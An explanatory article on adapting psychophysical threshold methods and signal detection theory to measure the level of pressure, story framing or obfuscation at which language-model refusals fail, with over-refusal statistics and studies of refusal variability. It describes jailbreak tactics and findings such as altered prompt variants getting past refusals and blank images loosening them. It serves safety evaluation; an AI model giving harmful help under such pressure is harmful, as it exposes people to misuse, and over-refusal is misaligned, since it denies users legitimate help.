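# Estimating the level of pressure, framing or obfuscation at which a language model's refusals fail

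## Refusals, their failures and the idea of a threshold

Developers train large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, to decline some requests, such as those for help with a weapon or a fraud. A refusal is a reply in which the model declines to do what the user asked. A model that refuses a blunt request may comply when the user insists (pressure), when the request comes inside a story (framing), or when its wording hides what it is about (obfuscation). These changes come in degrees. A user can insist once or ten times, and can disguise one word or all of them, so it makes sense to ask at what level a model's refusals fail.

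Since the nineteenth century, psychologists have measured how faint a light or sound can be before people stop noticing it. Their methods estimate this threshold in fairly few trials and with a margin of error. The same methods could in principle estimate the point at which a language model's refusals fail.

### Refusals, safety failures and judges

Which requests a model should refuse depends on its developer's rules. OpenAI publishes its rules as the Model Spec, which the company's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as its formal framework for model behaviour. According to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, the company intended the February 2025 version to cover every reason for its models to refuse. A safety failure is a reply or action that provides something the model should withhold under its developer's rules, so the same reply can be a failure for one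 company's model and correct behaviour for another's.

The opposite mistake is over-refusal, the refusal of a harmless request. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) gives the example "How do I kill a Python process?", a programmer's question about stopping a program. Of the safe prompts in XSTest, a test set for this mistake, the small open model Llama-3-8B refused about 4% and Qwen-2.5-7B less than half a percent. Harder test sets give much higher rates. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, sent 1,319 harmless requests that sound risky to 17 open models, and depending on the model and its settings the refusal rate lay anywhere between 3.5% and 87.4%. A model that refused everything would never fail under any pressure and would be of no use to anyone, so a threshold for harmful requests means little without the over-refusal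 rate beside it. (Zhang and colleagues use the phrase "refusal threshold" for something else, namely how readily a model refuses overall. In psychophysics that quantity is the criterion, and a threshold is a position on the scale of inputs.)

A judge, either a person or another language model, reads each reply and scores it as a refusal or a safety failure. With tens of thousands of replies, the judge is usually a model. Judges agree well on whether a reply is a refusal. Zhang and colleagues had two judge models label 85,927 answers, and the two gave the same verdict on 95.3% of them. Judges agree much less on whether a non-refusal is harmful. In *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff*, findings on over-refusal correlated at 0.990 between judges, while findings on harmful compliance correlated at only 0.356 for borderline replies.

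A crude judge can also count failures that didn't happen. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) had a model answer each of 50 harmful requests 100 times and counted the requests with at least one failure. A scorer that only looked for stock refusal phrases put the share at 100%. Two other automatic scorers put it at 80% and 50%, and manual inspection put it at about 42%. Some of the responses wrongly scored as failures were incoherent text that happened to contain words from the request. Any measured threshold therefore depends on the judge as well as the model, and a looser judge will give a lower threshold.

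Much of the evidence on failed refusals comes from people who tried to cause them. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines red-teaming as a systematic search by dedicated people or teams for a system's vulnerabilities and potential for misuse. Jailbreaking is a narrower activity, writing prompts that get past a system's safeguards and make it produce harmful content. A prompt or technique that does this is called a jailbreak.

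### Why a model refuses once and answers the next time

A language model writes its reply in tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every step it computes a probability for each possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called the temperature controls how often the draw departs from the most likely token. Early draws can strongly affect the rest of the reply. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B mostly opens refusals with "I", as in "I cannot", and most often opens compliant replies with "The" or "To". If both kinds of opening are reasonably likely, the model may refuse a prompt on one run and answer it on another.

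In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) measured how often a model's response to the same harmful prompt varies between refusal and compliance. Larsen ran 876 harmful prompts on four open models of modest size. Each model received each prompt 20 times, with five random seeds (the numbers that initialize random sampling) at each of four temperatures. A judge model labelled every reply as refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the prompts got more than one label. Even at temperature zero, where the software always picks the likeliest token, 5% to 12% of prompts changed label between seeds. Larsen attributes this to rounding differences in the hardware and inconsistent scoring by the judge.

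The amount of wavering differed widely between prompts. On 68% of them, Llama 3.1 8B's replies got the same label all 20 times. Its replies to a given request about self-harm almost always got the same label, while on requests for copyrighted text the most common label covered only 57% of replies on average. Chance therefore has little effect on most requests but decides the outcome for a minority. Larger commercial models also waver on some prompts. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, gave six of them prompts from public test sets, excluded the plainly harmful ones, and repeated each refused prompt four times. Each model had between 9 and 144 prompts that it both refused and answered at least once during the repeats.

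A model refuses a given prompt with some probability, and a single reply is a weak estimate of that probability. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference* (2026) points out that most safety benchmarks, the fixed sets of prompts that developers use to compare models, take only one reply per prompt.

Partial compliance also makes the failure rate harder to define. In Larsen's data, one request for harmful instructions drew 3 refusals, 9 partial answers and 8 full ones. The failure rate is 40% if only full answers count as failures and 85% if partial ones count too. If a method needs a yes or a no from every trial, the experimenter has to decide beforehand whether a partial answer is a failure.

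### What psychophysics means by a threshold

Psychophysics is the branch of psychology that relates the physical strength of a stimulus to what a person perceives. The German physicist and philosopher Gustav Fechner named it and developed its first methods in 1860. People notice a faint tone on some presentations and miss the identical tone on others, so a threshold is not a sharp line between stimuli they always notice and stimuli they always miss. Charles Peirce and Joseph Jastrow tested how well people tell weights apart and concluded that any difference, however small, had some effect on judgement.

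Psychologists therefore treat the threshold as a point on a curve. The curve, called the psychometric function, gives the probability that a person reports noticing a stimulus at each intensity. The threshold is the intensity at which that probability reaches a value the experimenter has chosen. *Adaptive Psychophysical Procedures* (Treutwein, 1995), a review of the field, gives 50% as the usual value for yes-or-no experiments.

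Fechner's method of constant stimuli fixes a set of intensities in advance and presents each many times. It works, but it wastes trials. Suppose ten intensities are tested with twenty trials each, and the subject misses nearly everything up to the fifth and notices nearly everything from the eighth. Then 160 of the 200 trials were spent on intensities where the answer was hardly in doubt. Treutwein treats the subject's and the experimenter's time as the resource these experiments use, and measures it in trials. To save trials, psychologists began to choose each stimulus based on earlier answers. In the staircase that Georg von Békésy introduced for hearing in 1960, the sound gets quieter as long as the listener reports hearing it and louder as soon as the listener does not, so the trials gather around the threshold. Laboratory computers later made it practical to base each choice on all the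 previous answers.

The adaptive methods in Treutwein's review require each trial to have one of two outcomes, the stimuli to lie along a single dimension, and trials not to influence one another. Even the methods that assume least about the curve relating responses to stimulus intensity require it to rise steadily.

### From the senses to refusals

The terms carry over one for one:

| In psychophysics | In a test of refusals |
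|---|---|
| Intensity of the stimulus | Level: the input's position on a graded scale of pressure, framing or obfuscation |
| One presentation of the stimulus | One trial: a query to the model at a chosen level |
| "Detected" | Safety failure |
| "Not detected" | Refusal |
| Threshold: the intensity that the subject detects in, say, half of the trials | Threshold: the level at which the probability of a safety failure reaches a stated value |

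The value judgement turns round on the way. A low threshold means keen hearing in a person and weak refusals in a model.

The scale is the weakest part of the analogy. No instrument measures pressure the way a meter measures the loudness of a tone, so the experimenter has to write the inputs and put them in order. Nothing guarantees that the steps are equal or that failures become more frequent at each one. Treutwein leaves out problems in which the stimuli have no natural order or vary in several ways at once, and a careless set of prompts has both defects. Wording also matters, apart from the level. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that a refusal of one prompt does not show that the model refuses the same request in other words. It is therefore better to treat a level as a set of inputs with several wordings. Readers also need the scale itself to interpret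 a threshold reported as "level 6".

In other respects a model is a better subject than a person. A listener remembers the last tone, so psychologists interleave separate runs to keep one trial from affecting the next. With a model, the tester can remove all trace of the previous trial by opening a new conversation. Jordan asked nine commercial models for critical judgements about kinds of institutions, either directly or just after the model had refused a larger version of the same request. Anthropic's Opus 5 answered 29.3% of the time when asked directly and 65.8% of the time after refusing the larger request, while the rate for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 24.7% to 1.7%. Even a harmless factual question beforehand lowered the answer rate on all nine models, by about 18 percentage points on average. Running a staircase inside a single conversation would let effects of this size distort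 its estimate. When the pressure itself is a long exchange, the whole exchange is one trial, and the tester opens a new conversation after it.

The company that runs a model can replace it between two sessions without changing its name, though the model itself doesn't tire or lose interest. Only one of Jordan's nine models was a fixed version.

A tester can also run many trials on a model at once. Larsen collected 70,080 replies, which would take a single human listener nearly sixty hours at three seconds a trial. Economising on trials is still worthwhile, because Larsen's total covers only a single level for each request, without added pressure. Ten levels would have taken 700,800 replies, and a second kind of pressure as many again, with a judge's verdict to pay for on each. Methods that wait for one answer before choosing the next input are also harder to run in parallel, although a tester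 can run separate staircases for many requests at once.

With open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, the tester can read the probabilities from which the software draws the reply, which is impossible with a human subject. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, the first token served as a stand-in for refusal, as "I" opened the large majority of Llama-3.1-8B's refusals and almost none of its compliant answers. The probability of that token is a graded measure, whereas a single sampled reply gives only a yes or a no. *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts* describes a method that also uses these probabilities. It identifies failure-prone cases as well as plain sampling does with up to 30 times as many replies. The first token shows whether a refusal is coming, but not whether an answer given instead is harmful. If a company lets users see only the text of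 replies, the tester has to sample many replies and count the refusals.

### Whether, how often and at what level

Reports that a model's safeguards "failed" can answer any of three questions: whether any input at all produces a safety failure, how often failures occur on a given set of inputs, or what the threshold is, meaning the level of pressure, framing or obfuscation at which failures begin.

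A model whose refusals rarely fail can still be vulnerable to a determined user who tries many versions of a prompt. In *Prompt Injection Evaluations* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o refused more than 94% of slightly altered versions of prompts that normally bring a refusal, but about a third of the original prompts had at least one altered version that got through.

A failure rate also doesn't determine a threshold. Suppose two models both fail on half of a graded test. One refuses everything in the lower half of the scale and nothing in the upper half, so its threshold is in the middle. The other has a 50% chance of failing at every level, so more pressure doesn't make it more likely to fail.

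Red-teaming mostly addresses the first question. Jailbreak benchmarks address the second, and *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) defines their task as measuring how often, and under which transformations of the prompt, a model produces what it should refuse. Neither method by itself gives the level at which refusals fail. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application* observes that free-form red-teaming finds unexpected failures but produces test items of unknown difficulty. Items can't be placed on a scale unless their difficulty is known.

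Existing work only partly addresses the level at which refusals fail. Some studies measure refusal at several levels of a variable other than pressure on a harmful request. *RefusalBench* (2025) contains questions with flaws of low, medium and high intensity that a model should decline to answer. Refusal rates rose at each step for every model, by 47 percentage points on average between low and medium. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) keeps the prompts the same and plots refusal and over-refusal against the strength of a direct intervention in the model's internal activity. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) estimates thresholds for a different behaviour, an AI agent handing a decision to a human. These thresholds differed by 25 percentage points between two sizes of the same model and by 38 between two others, which is a reason to measure thresholds instead of guessing them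 from a model's size or family.

Other studies choose test items adaptively but have no scale of pressure. They rely on item response theory, a statistical method from examinations that assigns a difficulty to each question and an ability to each candidate. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) presents a study that fitted such models to eight safety benchmarks and 192 language models. For several of the benchmarks, about ten well-chosen items were enough, which reduced the number of items by 97% to 99%. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* reports a reduction of up to 99.7% on one benchmark. These results are the best sign so far that adaptive testing makes refusal testing more efficient. But the procedure moves from one request to another to produce a score for the model, and does not measure how hard a user must press on a single request before the refusal fails.

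Psychophysical methods are in current use, including on language models. *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs* (2025) applies classical psychophysics to models' estimates of length, location, distance and duration. *Amortized Bayesian Experimental Design with In-Context Knowledge Conditioning* (November 2026) uses QUEST+ and Psi-marginal, two modern descendants of the field's Bayesian methods, on simulated human participants. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have run a staircase, QUEST or one of QUEST's relatives on a language model's refusals. Any figure for the queries these methods would save in that setting is an extrapolation from human experiments, simulations and related work on benchmarks.

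## The psychometric function: threshold, slope, floor and ceiling

Staircases, QUEST and their relatives all estimate points on the psychometric function. In *The Psychometric Function*, a standard account of how to fit such curves, Wichmann and Hill (2001) use a form with four parameters. With letters suited to refusals, the probability of a safety failure at level $x$ is

$$p(x) = g + (1 - g - l)\,F\big(b(x - a)\big), \qquad F(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

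$F$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that climbs from 0 to 1 and passes through one half at $z = 0$.

The floor, $g$, is the failure rate with no pressure. It is above zero if the model sometimes answers the blunt request, or if the judge sometimes mistakes a refusal for a failure. At the highest levels, the model still refuses a share $l$ of trials, so the ceiling is $1 - l$. The threshold, $a$, is the level at which the curve is halfway from floor to ceiling. The slope, $b$, sets how fast the curve climbs at the threshold. Each further level multiplies the odds $F/(1-F)$ by $e^b$.

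Refusals at the top of the scale do not always show that there is a ceiling. *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration*, a study of errors in perception, counts as lapses only the errors that would remain however strong the stimulus became, because errors on the easiest stimuli tested can also mean that the range was too short. If a model refuses 30% of the time at the top level and its failure rate is still rising, a higher level might have overcome those refusals.

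Wichmann and Hill consider the floor and ceiling to be of secondary scientific interest, since in people they come from guessing and inattention. For refusals, both matter in their own right, because the floor is the failure rate users meet without trying to get around refusals, and a ceiling well below 100% means that some refusals hold under the most pressure the tester could apply.

The S shape is an assumption. In *A Costly-information Foundation for Psychometric Curves*, Jake Zhang (2025) derives it for a decision-maker who must expend effort to tell similar stimuli apart, and predicts a steeper curve when more is at stake. A language model needs no incentive to be precise, so a tester should check the shape against the data.

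Suppose a scale of pressure runs from 0 to 12, and for one request $g = 0.02$, $l = 0.10$, $a = 6$ and $b = 1.2$. The formula then gives these failure rates:

| Level | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a safety failure | 2% | 3% | 9% | 46% | 83% | 89% | 90% |

Most of the curve's rise happens in the middle. It takes about 3.7 levels to go from 10% to 90% of the way between floor and ceiling, and at its steepest it gains 26 percentage points per level.

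### A threshold needs a target

Solving the formula for the level at which the failure rate reaches a target $t$ gives

$$x_t = a + \frac{1}{b}\,\ln\frac{t - g}{1 - l - t}$$

For the request above, the failure rate reaches 5% near level 3.2, 10% near 4.1, 50% near 6.2 and 80% near 7.7. Someone who reports "the threshold" without naming the target failure rate could mean any of these levels. Some target rates have no corresponding level. The failure rate never falls to 1%, because the floor is 2%, and it never reaches 95%.

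Which of two models looks safer can depend on the target failure rate. A second model might have the same floor and ceiling as the first, but a halfway threshold of 7 instead of 6 and a shallower slope of 0.6. Judged by the halfway point, the second model looks safer because it withstands more pressure. But its failure rate reaches 5% at about level 1.4, a much lower level than for the first model.

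METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, always states the success probability that defines its threshold. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* fits a logistic curve to each model's success rate on tasks of different lengths, measured by how long a human expert would take. It reports a "50% time horizon" and an "80% time horizon", the task lengths at which the model succeeds with those probabilities.

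The halfway point is a good target for comparing versions of a model because it depends least on the rest of the curve. It is a poor safety limit because the model in the example complies almost half the time at level 6, and if 10,000 users pressed this request only as far as level 4, about 930 would get an answer. A developer should choose the target based on how much harm one answer does and how many people are likely to press that hard. A 10% failure rate might be tolerable for song lyrics, but even 5% is too high for help with a weapon, particularly since users can try more than once.

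Low targets are harder to estimate because they depend on every parameter. If the slope in the example were 1.0 instead of 1.2, the halfway threshold would stay at 6, but the 5% level would drop from 3.2 to 2.7. With the original slope and a floor of 4% instead of 2%, the 5% level would drop to 2.3. METR (2026) warns, in a January post on the limitations of time horizons, that its 80% figures are not fully independent of its 50% figures, since a curve with two free parameters can't fit both ends separately. Better results at one end can worsen the estimate at the other. Estimating a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task length, and if 2% of the tasks were faulty, every model's 99% horizon would come out as zero. Similarly, at the other end of the curve, a 1% target for refusal failures can't be measured if the judge wrongly scores 2% of refusals as failures.

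A sensible report would give the level at which the failure rate reaches a low target, chosen according to the harm at stake and estimated from trials placed near that level. It would also give the halfway threshold and the slope. Failure rates far too low for such trials to measure need other methods.

### One request, many requests, one model

Suppose refusals fail abruptly at level 3 for one request and at level 9 for another. The average failure rate across the two is 0% below level 3, 50% between levels 3 and 9, and 100% above level 9. A tester who pools the trials, with equally many at each whole level, and fits one logistic curve from 0 to 100% gets a threshold of 6 and a gentle slope of about 0.55. That threshold describes neither request, since at level 6 refusals always fail for the first and never for the second. The fitted curve also predicts a 10% failure rate at level 2, where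 refusals hold for both requests.

Psychologists found this problem in learning curves. As *One Giant Leap for Categorizers* recounts, Estes warned that infinitely many sets of individual curves can produce the same mean curve. If every participant discovers a rule suddenly, but each at a different moment, the group appears to learn gradually. *Slow or sudden* makes the same point about animal experiments, in which group averages hide how quickly many animals go from novice to expert. When each request fails abruptly, the pooled curve is a running count of the requests whose thresholds have been passed. Its slope then measures how much the thresholds differ between requests and doesn't show whether the model responds inconsistently to any one of them.

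Results on language models contain this kind of mixture. GPT-5's 50% time horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes, but its chance of success was not 50% on every task of that length. METR reports that, of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, the model always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Refusal rates are mixtures too. The 83.1% that Larsen measured for Llama 3.1 8B came mostly from prompts that got the same label on every run.

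Pooling also makes the floor and ceiling ambiguous. A ceiling of 90% on one request means the model still refuses it one time in ten under the heaviest pressure. A pooled ceiling of 90% could instead mean that, at that pressure, the model always complies with nine requests in ten and always refuses the tenth. A user who keeps trying would get past the refusals only in the first case.

For a class of requests, such as those about fraud, a tester can reasonably draw either the curve for a typical request or the curve for a request drawn at random. Suppose that every request has the same curve as the worked example except for its threshold, and that the thresholds are normally distributed around 6 with a standard deviation of 2 levels. Both curves are halfway up at level 6, but the probability of failure reaches 5% at level 3.2 for the typical request and at about 1.4 for the random one, because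 the requests with the lowest thresholds account for most of the failures at low levels.

*METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis of the time-horizon results, found the same split between the two definitions, which agreed exactly at 50% success but differed by roughly a factor of ten at 80%. Commenters who work with METR disputed the size of the gap. They argued that METR's simpler curve already absorbs much of the variation between tasks. One of them used a similar model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's own, whereas the reanalysis got far shorter ones. The distinction is therefore sound, but how much it matters depends on how the analyst models the variation between tasks.

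A developer needs the random-request curve to forecast the number of failures, and the requests used to draw it should match the mix that users send. The separate thresholds are more useful for finding out what to repair.

A model's overall threshold depends on the set of requests used to measure it. If 80% of the requests in a test have a threshold of 3 and 20% have a threshold of 9, the pooled failure rate passes 50% at level 3. If the proportions are reversed, it passes 50% at level 9, even though the model is the same. In a March analysis of its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) considers the choice of tasks the most important source of uncertainty in its horizon estimates, often amounting to a factor of two in either direction.

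It is safer to fit the curves first and average afterwards. Hernández-Cámara, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025), in *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models*, showed models faint patterns and asked, in 25 different wordings, whether they could see any. They fitted a separate curve for each wording and each fineness of pattern, took the 50% point of each curve, and then averaged these points over the wordings. Another solution is to include the differences between items in the formula. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) does this for models that may decline to answer if they are not confident enough. Its logistic curve includes the question's difficulty and the model's confidence, so the 50% point can differ between questions.

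### What a wrong floor or ceiling does to the threshold

Fitting four parameters takes many trials, so testers are tempted to fix some of them in advance. *Fitting the psychometric function* (Treutwein and Strasburger, 1999) notes that experimenters often don't check how well these default values hold, and that a wrong one can shift the threshold estimate by an unknown amount.

Maximum likelihood, the usual fitting method, picks the curve under which the observed results would have been most probable. If the tester fixes the ceiling at 100%, a steep curve puts the probability of failure at high levels extremely close to 1, which makes even a single refusal at those levels nearly impossible. The fit can account for such a refusal only by flattening the whole curve.

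Wichmann and Hill illustrate this with an imaginary observer who has 50 trials at each of six intensities. On the last trial at the highest intensity, the observer blinks and guesses wrong. That one error cuts the fitted slope from 1.045 to 0.560 if the ceiling is fixed at 100%, but hardly changes it, to 1.062, if the ceiling is free to vary. They then simulated 672,000 experiments with lapse rates of up to 5%. Fixing the ceiling at 100% made slopes up to 30% too shallow and moved thresholds by up to about 8% of the range of stimuli. Adding trials narrowed the confidence intervals without reducing the bias, so with 960 trials the 95% interval frequently missed the true value.

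The request in the worked example has a floor of 2% and a ceiling of 90%, which are further from 0 and 100% than these. Suppose a tester fixes the floor and ceiling at 0 and 100% and runs unlimited trials at every whole level. The estimated halfway threshold is then 6.5 instead of 6, which is tolerable, but the slope falls from 1.2 to about 0.66. The estimated 5% level, which matters more for safety than the halfway threshold, also shifts more, from 3.2 to 2.1.

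METR found the same effect in real data. Its logistic curve puts success on very short tasks near 100%, but language models occasionally fail them. When METR replaced Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes with successes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. A few failures on the easiest tasks had flattened the curve, which raised the 50% horizon and lowered the 80% horizon.

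Wichmann and Hill's remedy is to estimate the ceiling along with the other parameters, allowing $l$ to vary between 0 and 0.06, and they describe the resulting thresholds and slopes as essentially unbiased. Prins could not replicate that result in *The Lapse Rate Revisited* (2012) and found that systematic biases remained in both. According to the documentation of the Palamedes Toolbox, a software package for fitting these curves, this is because estimating the ceiling doesn't help if hardly any trials were run near it, since the data then contain virtually no information about where it is.

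Prins's correction matters a good deal for refusals. The limit of 0.06 reflects what is normal in attentive people and would rule out the 10% in the worked example. A model may keep refusing some requests far more often than that. The tester also can't assume a floor of zero. A refusal test is a yes-or-no experiment, and Wichmann and Hill point out that such experiments are just as sensitive to errors about the lower end. The solution is to run some trials at the bottom and top of the scale, where an adaptive method searching for the threshold would otherwise rarely test.

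### When to speak of a boundary

The slope determines whether a model has a "refusal boundary", a level with refusals on one side and failures on the other. The curve covers the middle four fifths of its rise in about $4.4/b$ levels. With a slope of 4.4 or more, that is at most one level, so every reasonable target gives nearly the same threshold, and "refuses up to level 5 and fails from level 6" is a fair description of that request. In the worked example the rise takes almost four levels, so it's more honest to give a range, such as 5% at level 3.2 and 80% at level 7.7. With a slope of 0.3, the rise would take more levels than the scale has. The formula would still produce a threshold, but no level would separate refusals from failures, and a table of failure rates would be more informative.

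The slope $b$ should be judged relative to the length of the scale and the size of its steps. Relabelling the levels 0 to 120 instead of 0 to 12 divides $b$ by ten but changes nothing about the model.

A steep slope estimate can also come from too little data. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) measured how large a flaw had to be before models rejected a problem. On one family of problems, Claude Opus 5 had a steep fitted slope of 17.2 per tenfold increase in flaw size, but this rested on a single rejection in 20, and a trend that strong would turn up by chance about a third of the time. Claude Fable 5.1's slope on the same family was only 1.96, but it came from 66 flawed problems and was very unlikely to be chance. The paper reports thresholds as brackets, such as 0.03% to 0.1% for Fable 5.1, and enters "not reached" for Opus 5.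 This format would also suit refusal thresholds. If a model refuses in every trial up to level 5 and fails to refuse in every trial from level 6 on, the best-fitting slope is infinite, and the tester knows only that the threshold lies between 5 and 6.

Differences in wording can blur the threshold for a request even when each wording has a sharp one. If refusals fail abruptly at level 5 for one wording and at level 8 for another, the request has a range of thresholds instead of a single one. *Prompt Injection Evaluations* introduced a measure called refusal boundary entropy, which rises as outcomes become more mixed across slight variants of a prompt. GPT-4.1 scored higher than GPT-4o, in large part because it partially complied nearly twice as often. Hernández-Cámara and colleagues also found that their estimates shifted strongly with the phrasing of the question.

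## Telling requests apart versus refusing less: sensitivity and criterion

A model's refusals can fail at a given level for two reasons. A disguise may have made harmful requests hard to tell from harmless ones, or the model may still tell them apart but have become more willing to answer all requests. The psychometric function for harmful requests can be identical in both cases. We can separate them using signal detection theory if we also measure the refusal rate on harmless requests. Psychologists use the theory to distinguish how well a listener hears a sound from how willing the listener is to report hearing it.

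### Two refusal rates, two quantities

*Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) describes an observer who has some amount of evidence on each trial that a signal is present, and who says yes if that amount exceeds a threshold called the criterion. For refusals, the signal is harm in the request and "yes" is a refusal. Some harmful requests look worse than others, so they form a bell curve along the scale of evidence. Harmless requests form another bell curve lower on the scale. If the curves overlap, no criterion avoids every mistake.

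The hit rate $h$ is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses, and the false alarm rate $f$ is the share of harmless requests that it refuses. A safety failure is now a miss. If every non-refusal counts as a failure, the failure rate of the psychometric function is $1 - h$. The function $z$ turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so that $z(0.5) = 0$, $z(0.95) = 1.64$ and $z(0.05) = -1.64$. Then

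$$d' = z(h) - z(f), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big(z(h) + z(f)\big)$$

The sensitivity $d'$ is the distance between the centres of the two bell curves, in standard deviations. When $d'$ is zero, the model's refusals don't distinguish harmful from harmless requests. The criterion $c$ is the position of the bar relative to the midpoint between the curves. It is negative for a model that refuses readily and positive for one that answers readily. Since $z$ is infinite at 0% and 100%, researchers often add half a refusal to each count and one trial to each total before calculating $d'$ and $c$.

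A model that refuses 95% of harmful requests and 20% of harmless ones has a $d'$ of 1.645 + 0.842 = 2.49 and a $c$ of −0.40. A model that refuses 80% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones has the same $d'$ but a $c$ of +0.40. The second model complies with four times as many harmful requests because its criterion for refusing is stricter, but it separates harmful from harmless requests equally well.

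Now suppose that the first model, pressed to level 6, refuses only half of the harmful requests. Its threshold is 6 whatever happens to the harmless ones, but the diagnosis depends on them:

| Harmless requests refused at level 6 | $d'$ | $c$ | Harmless requests it would refuse if the bar dropped until it again refused 95% of harmful ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6% | 2.49 | +1.24 | 20% |
| 20% | 0.84 | +0.42 | 79% |
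| 50% | 0 | 0 | 95% |

If harmless refusals fall to 0.6%, the model has only become more likely to answer requests in general, and a developer can restore the old behaviour by making it stricter under pressure. If they stay at 20%, the model has become worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Simply making it stricter would then leave it nearly useless, so it needs to get better at recognising disguised harm.

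The criterion $c$ can rise even when the bar for refusing hasn't moved relative to harmless requests. Here $c$ rises from −0.40 to +0.42 while harmless refusals stay at 20%, because $c$ is measured from the midpoint between the harmful and harmless curves, and that midpoint drops as the harmful curve moves towards the harmless one. It is therefore safer to look at $f$ as well as $c$. Even with both refusal rates, we can't tell a higher bar from a framing that makes every request look less harmful by the same amount, because both rates fall exactly the same way in either case.

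A single accuracy score doesn't separate a model's sensitivity from its criterion. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, studied a related decision, whether a model should use a tool. On one benchmark, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini had balanced accuracies of 0.65 and 0.64, but gemma rarely called the tool even when it should have, while Phi called it on most examples, including many where it shouldn't have.

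### What moves the bar

Adding a blank image to a request can be enough to shift a model's criterion, $c$, which Zhang and colleagues call the refusal threshold. They sent 655 harmful requests, alongside the harmless ones, to their 17 models, which accept both images and text, with and without a plain white image. Some models ran with their reasoning mode both off and on, which made 22 settings. The image clearly shifted the criterion in 17 of the 22 settings, making it stricter in 10 and looser in 7.

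Two of the looser models show why the harmless requests were necessary. The image roughly halved refusals of harmful requests in both, from 61.8% to 29.3% in one version of LLaVA-1.5 and from 48.2% to 23.8% in Pixtral-12B. LLaVA became readier to answer both kinds of request. Its refusals of harmless requests also fell, from 20.9% to 4.8%, so its $d'$ stayed at about 1.1 while $c$ rose from 0.25 to 1.10. Pixtral became worse at telling the requests apart. Its refusals of harmless requests barely changed, from 3.6% to 4.2%, and its $d'$ fell from 1.76 to 1.01.

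LLaVA's pattern was the more common one. In all 14 settings where refusals changed clearly on both sets of requests, they changed in the same direction. Sensitivity showed no clear change in 11 of the 22 settings, fell in 8 and rose in 3. In most settings the image came after the request, where it can't affect how the model processes the request's words, and refusals still shifted. This is some evidence that the image had a late effect on the decision to refuse, rather than making all requests look different to the model, though Zhang and colleagues make no claim about whether the models' judgement of harm changed.

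In one of their control conditions, neutral filler text with no image raised Gemma-3-12B's refusals of harmless requests from 4.5% to 29.6% and lowered MiMo-VL-7B's from 43.6% to 16.3%. If each level of a pressure scale makes the prompt longer, some of the measured effect may come from length alone, and whether length raises or lowers refusals will depend on the model.

System prompts, the standing instructions that an operator places before the user's message, also mainly affect the criterion. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, wrote 72 system prompts covering eight priorities (such as answering directly, refusing harm or asking for clarification) at three degrees of explicitness. They tested 13 models, ten of them on 600 unsafe and 250 safe requests. The priority accounted for about 29% of the variation in $c$ that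 the other factors left unexplained, but only 8% of the corresponding variation in $d'$. More explicit instructions lowered $c$ from 0.51 to 0.36 and had no significant effect on $d'$.

Average $c$ was 0.30 under prompts that put refusal first and 0.55 under prompts that put answering first, and it was higher under the answering-first prompts in all 13 models. At a $d'$ of 2.4, this increase would lower the refusal rate from about 82% to 74% for harmful requests and from about 7% to 4% for harmless ones. Differences between models were far larger, with $d'$ ranging from 0.98 for a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 to 4.08 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

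The top of that range is uncertain because Gemini, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 were tested on only 28 to 30 requests each. With the usual correction, a model that made no mistakes in one pass through 20 safe and 8 unsafe requests would score 3.57, whatever its true sensitivity. More importantly, the analysis counts every reply other than a refusal as a "no", so a clarifying question or a safe alternative offered in response to a harmful request is scored as a miss, even though it gives no harmful help. Gupta and Tanwisuth therefore warn that their $d'$ describes refusal behaviour and does not directly measure the recognition of harm.

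The theory also applies to a model's predictions about itself. Gondil (2026), in *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, asked four models (Llama 3.1 405B, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5) whether they would refuse a request, then sent them the same request in a new conversation. The 300 requests covered ten topics and five levels of harm, from clearly safe to clearly harmful, and each also came in two paraphrases. The signal here is the model's own later refusal, so $d'$ measures how well the model predicts its behavior, not how well it recognizes harm. It ranged from 2.40 for GPT-5.2 to 3.51 for Sonnet 4. Llama's $d'$ of 3.29 was much higher than GPT-5.2's, but Llama predicted refusal far too readily ($c = -0.86$) and was right only 80.0% of the time, compared with 88.9% for GPT-5.2.

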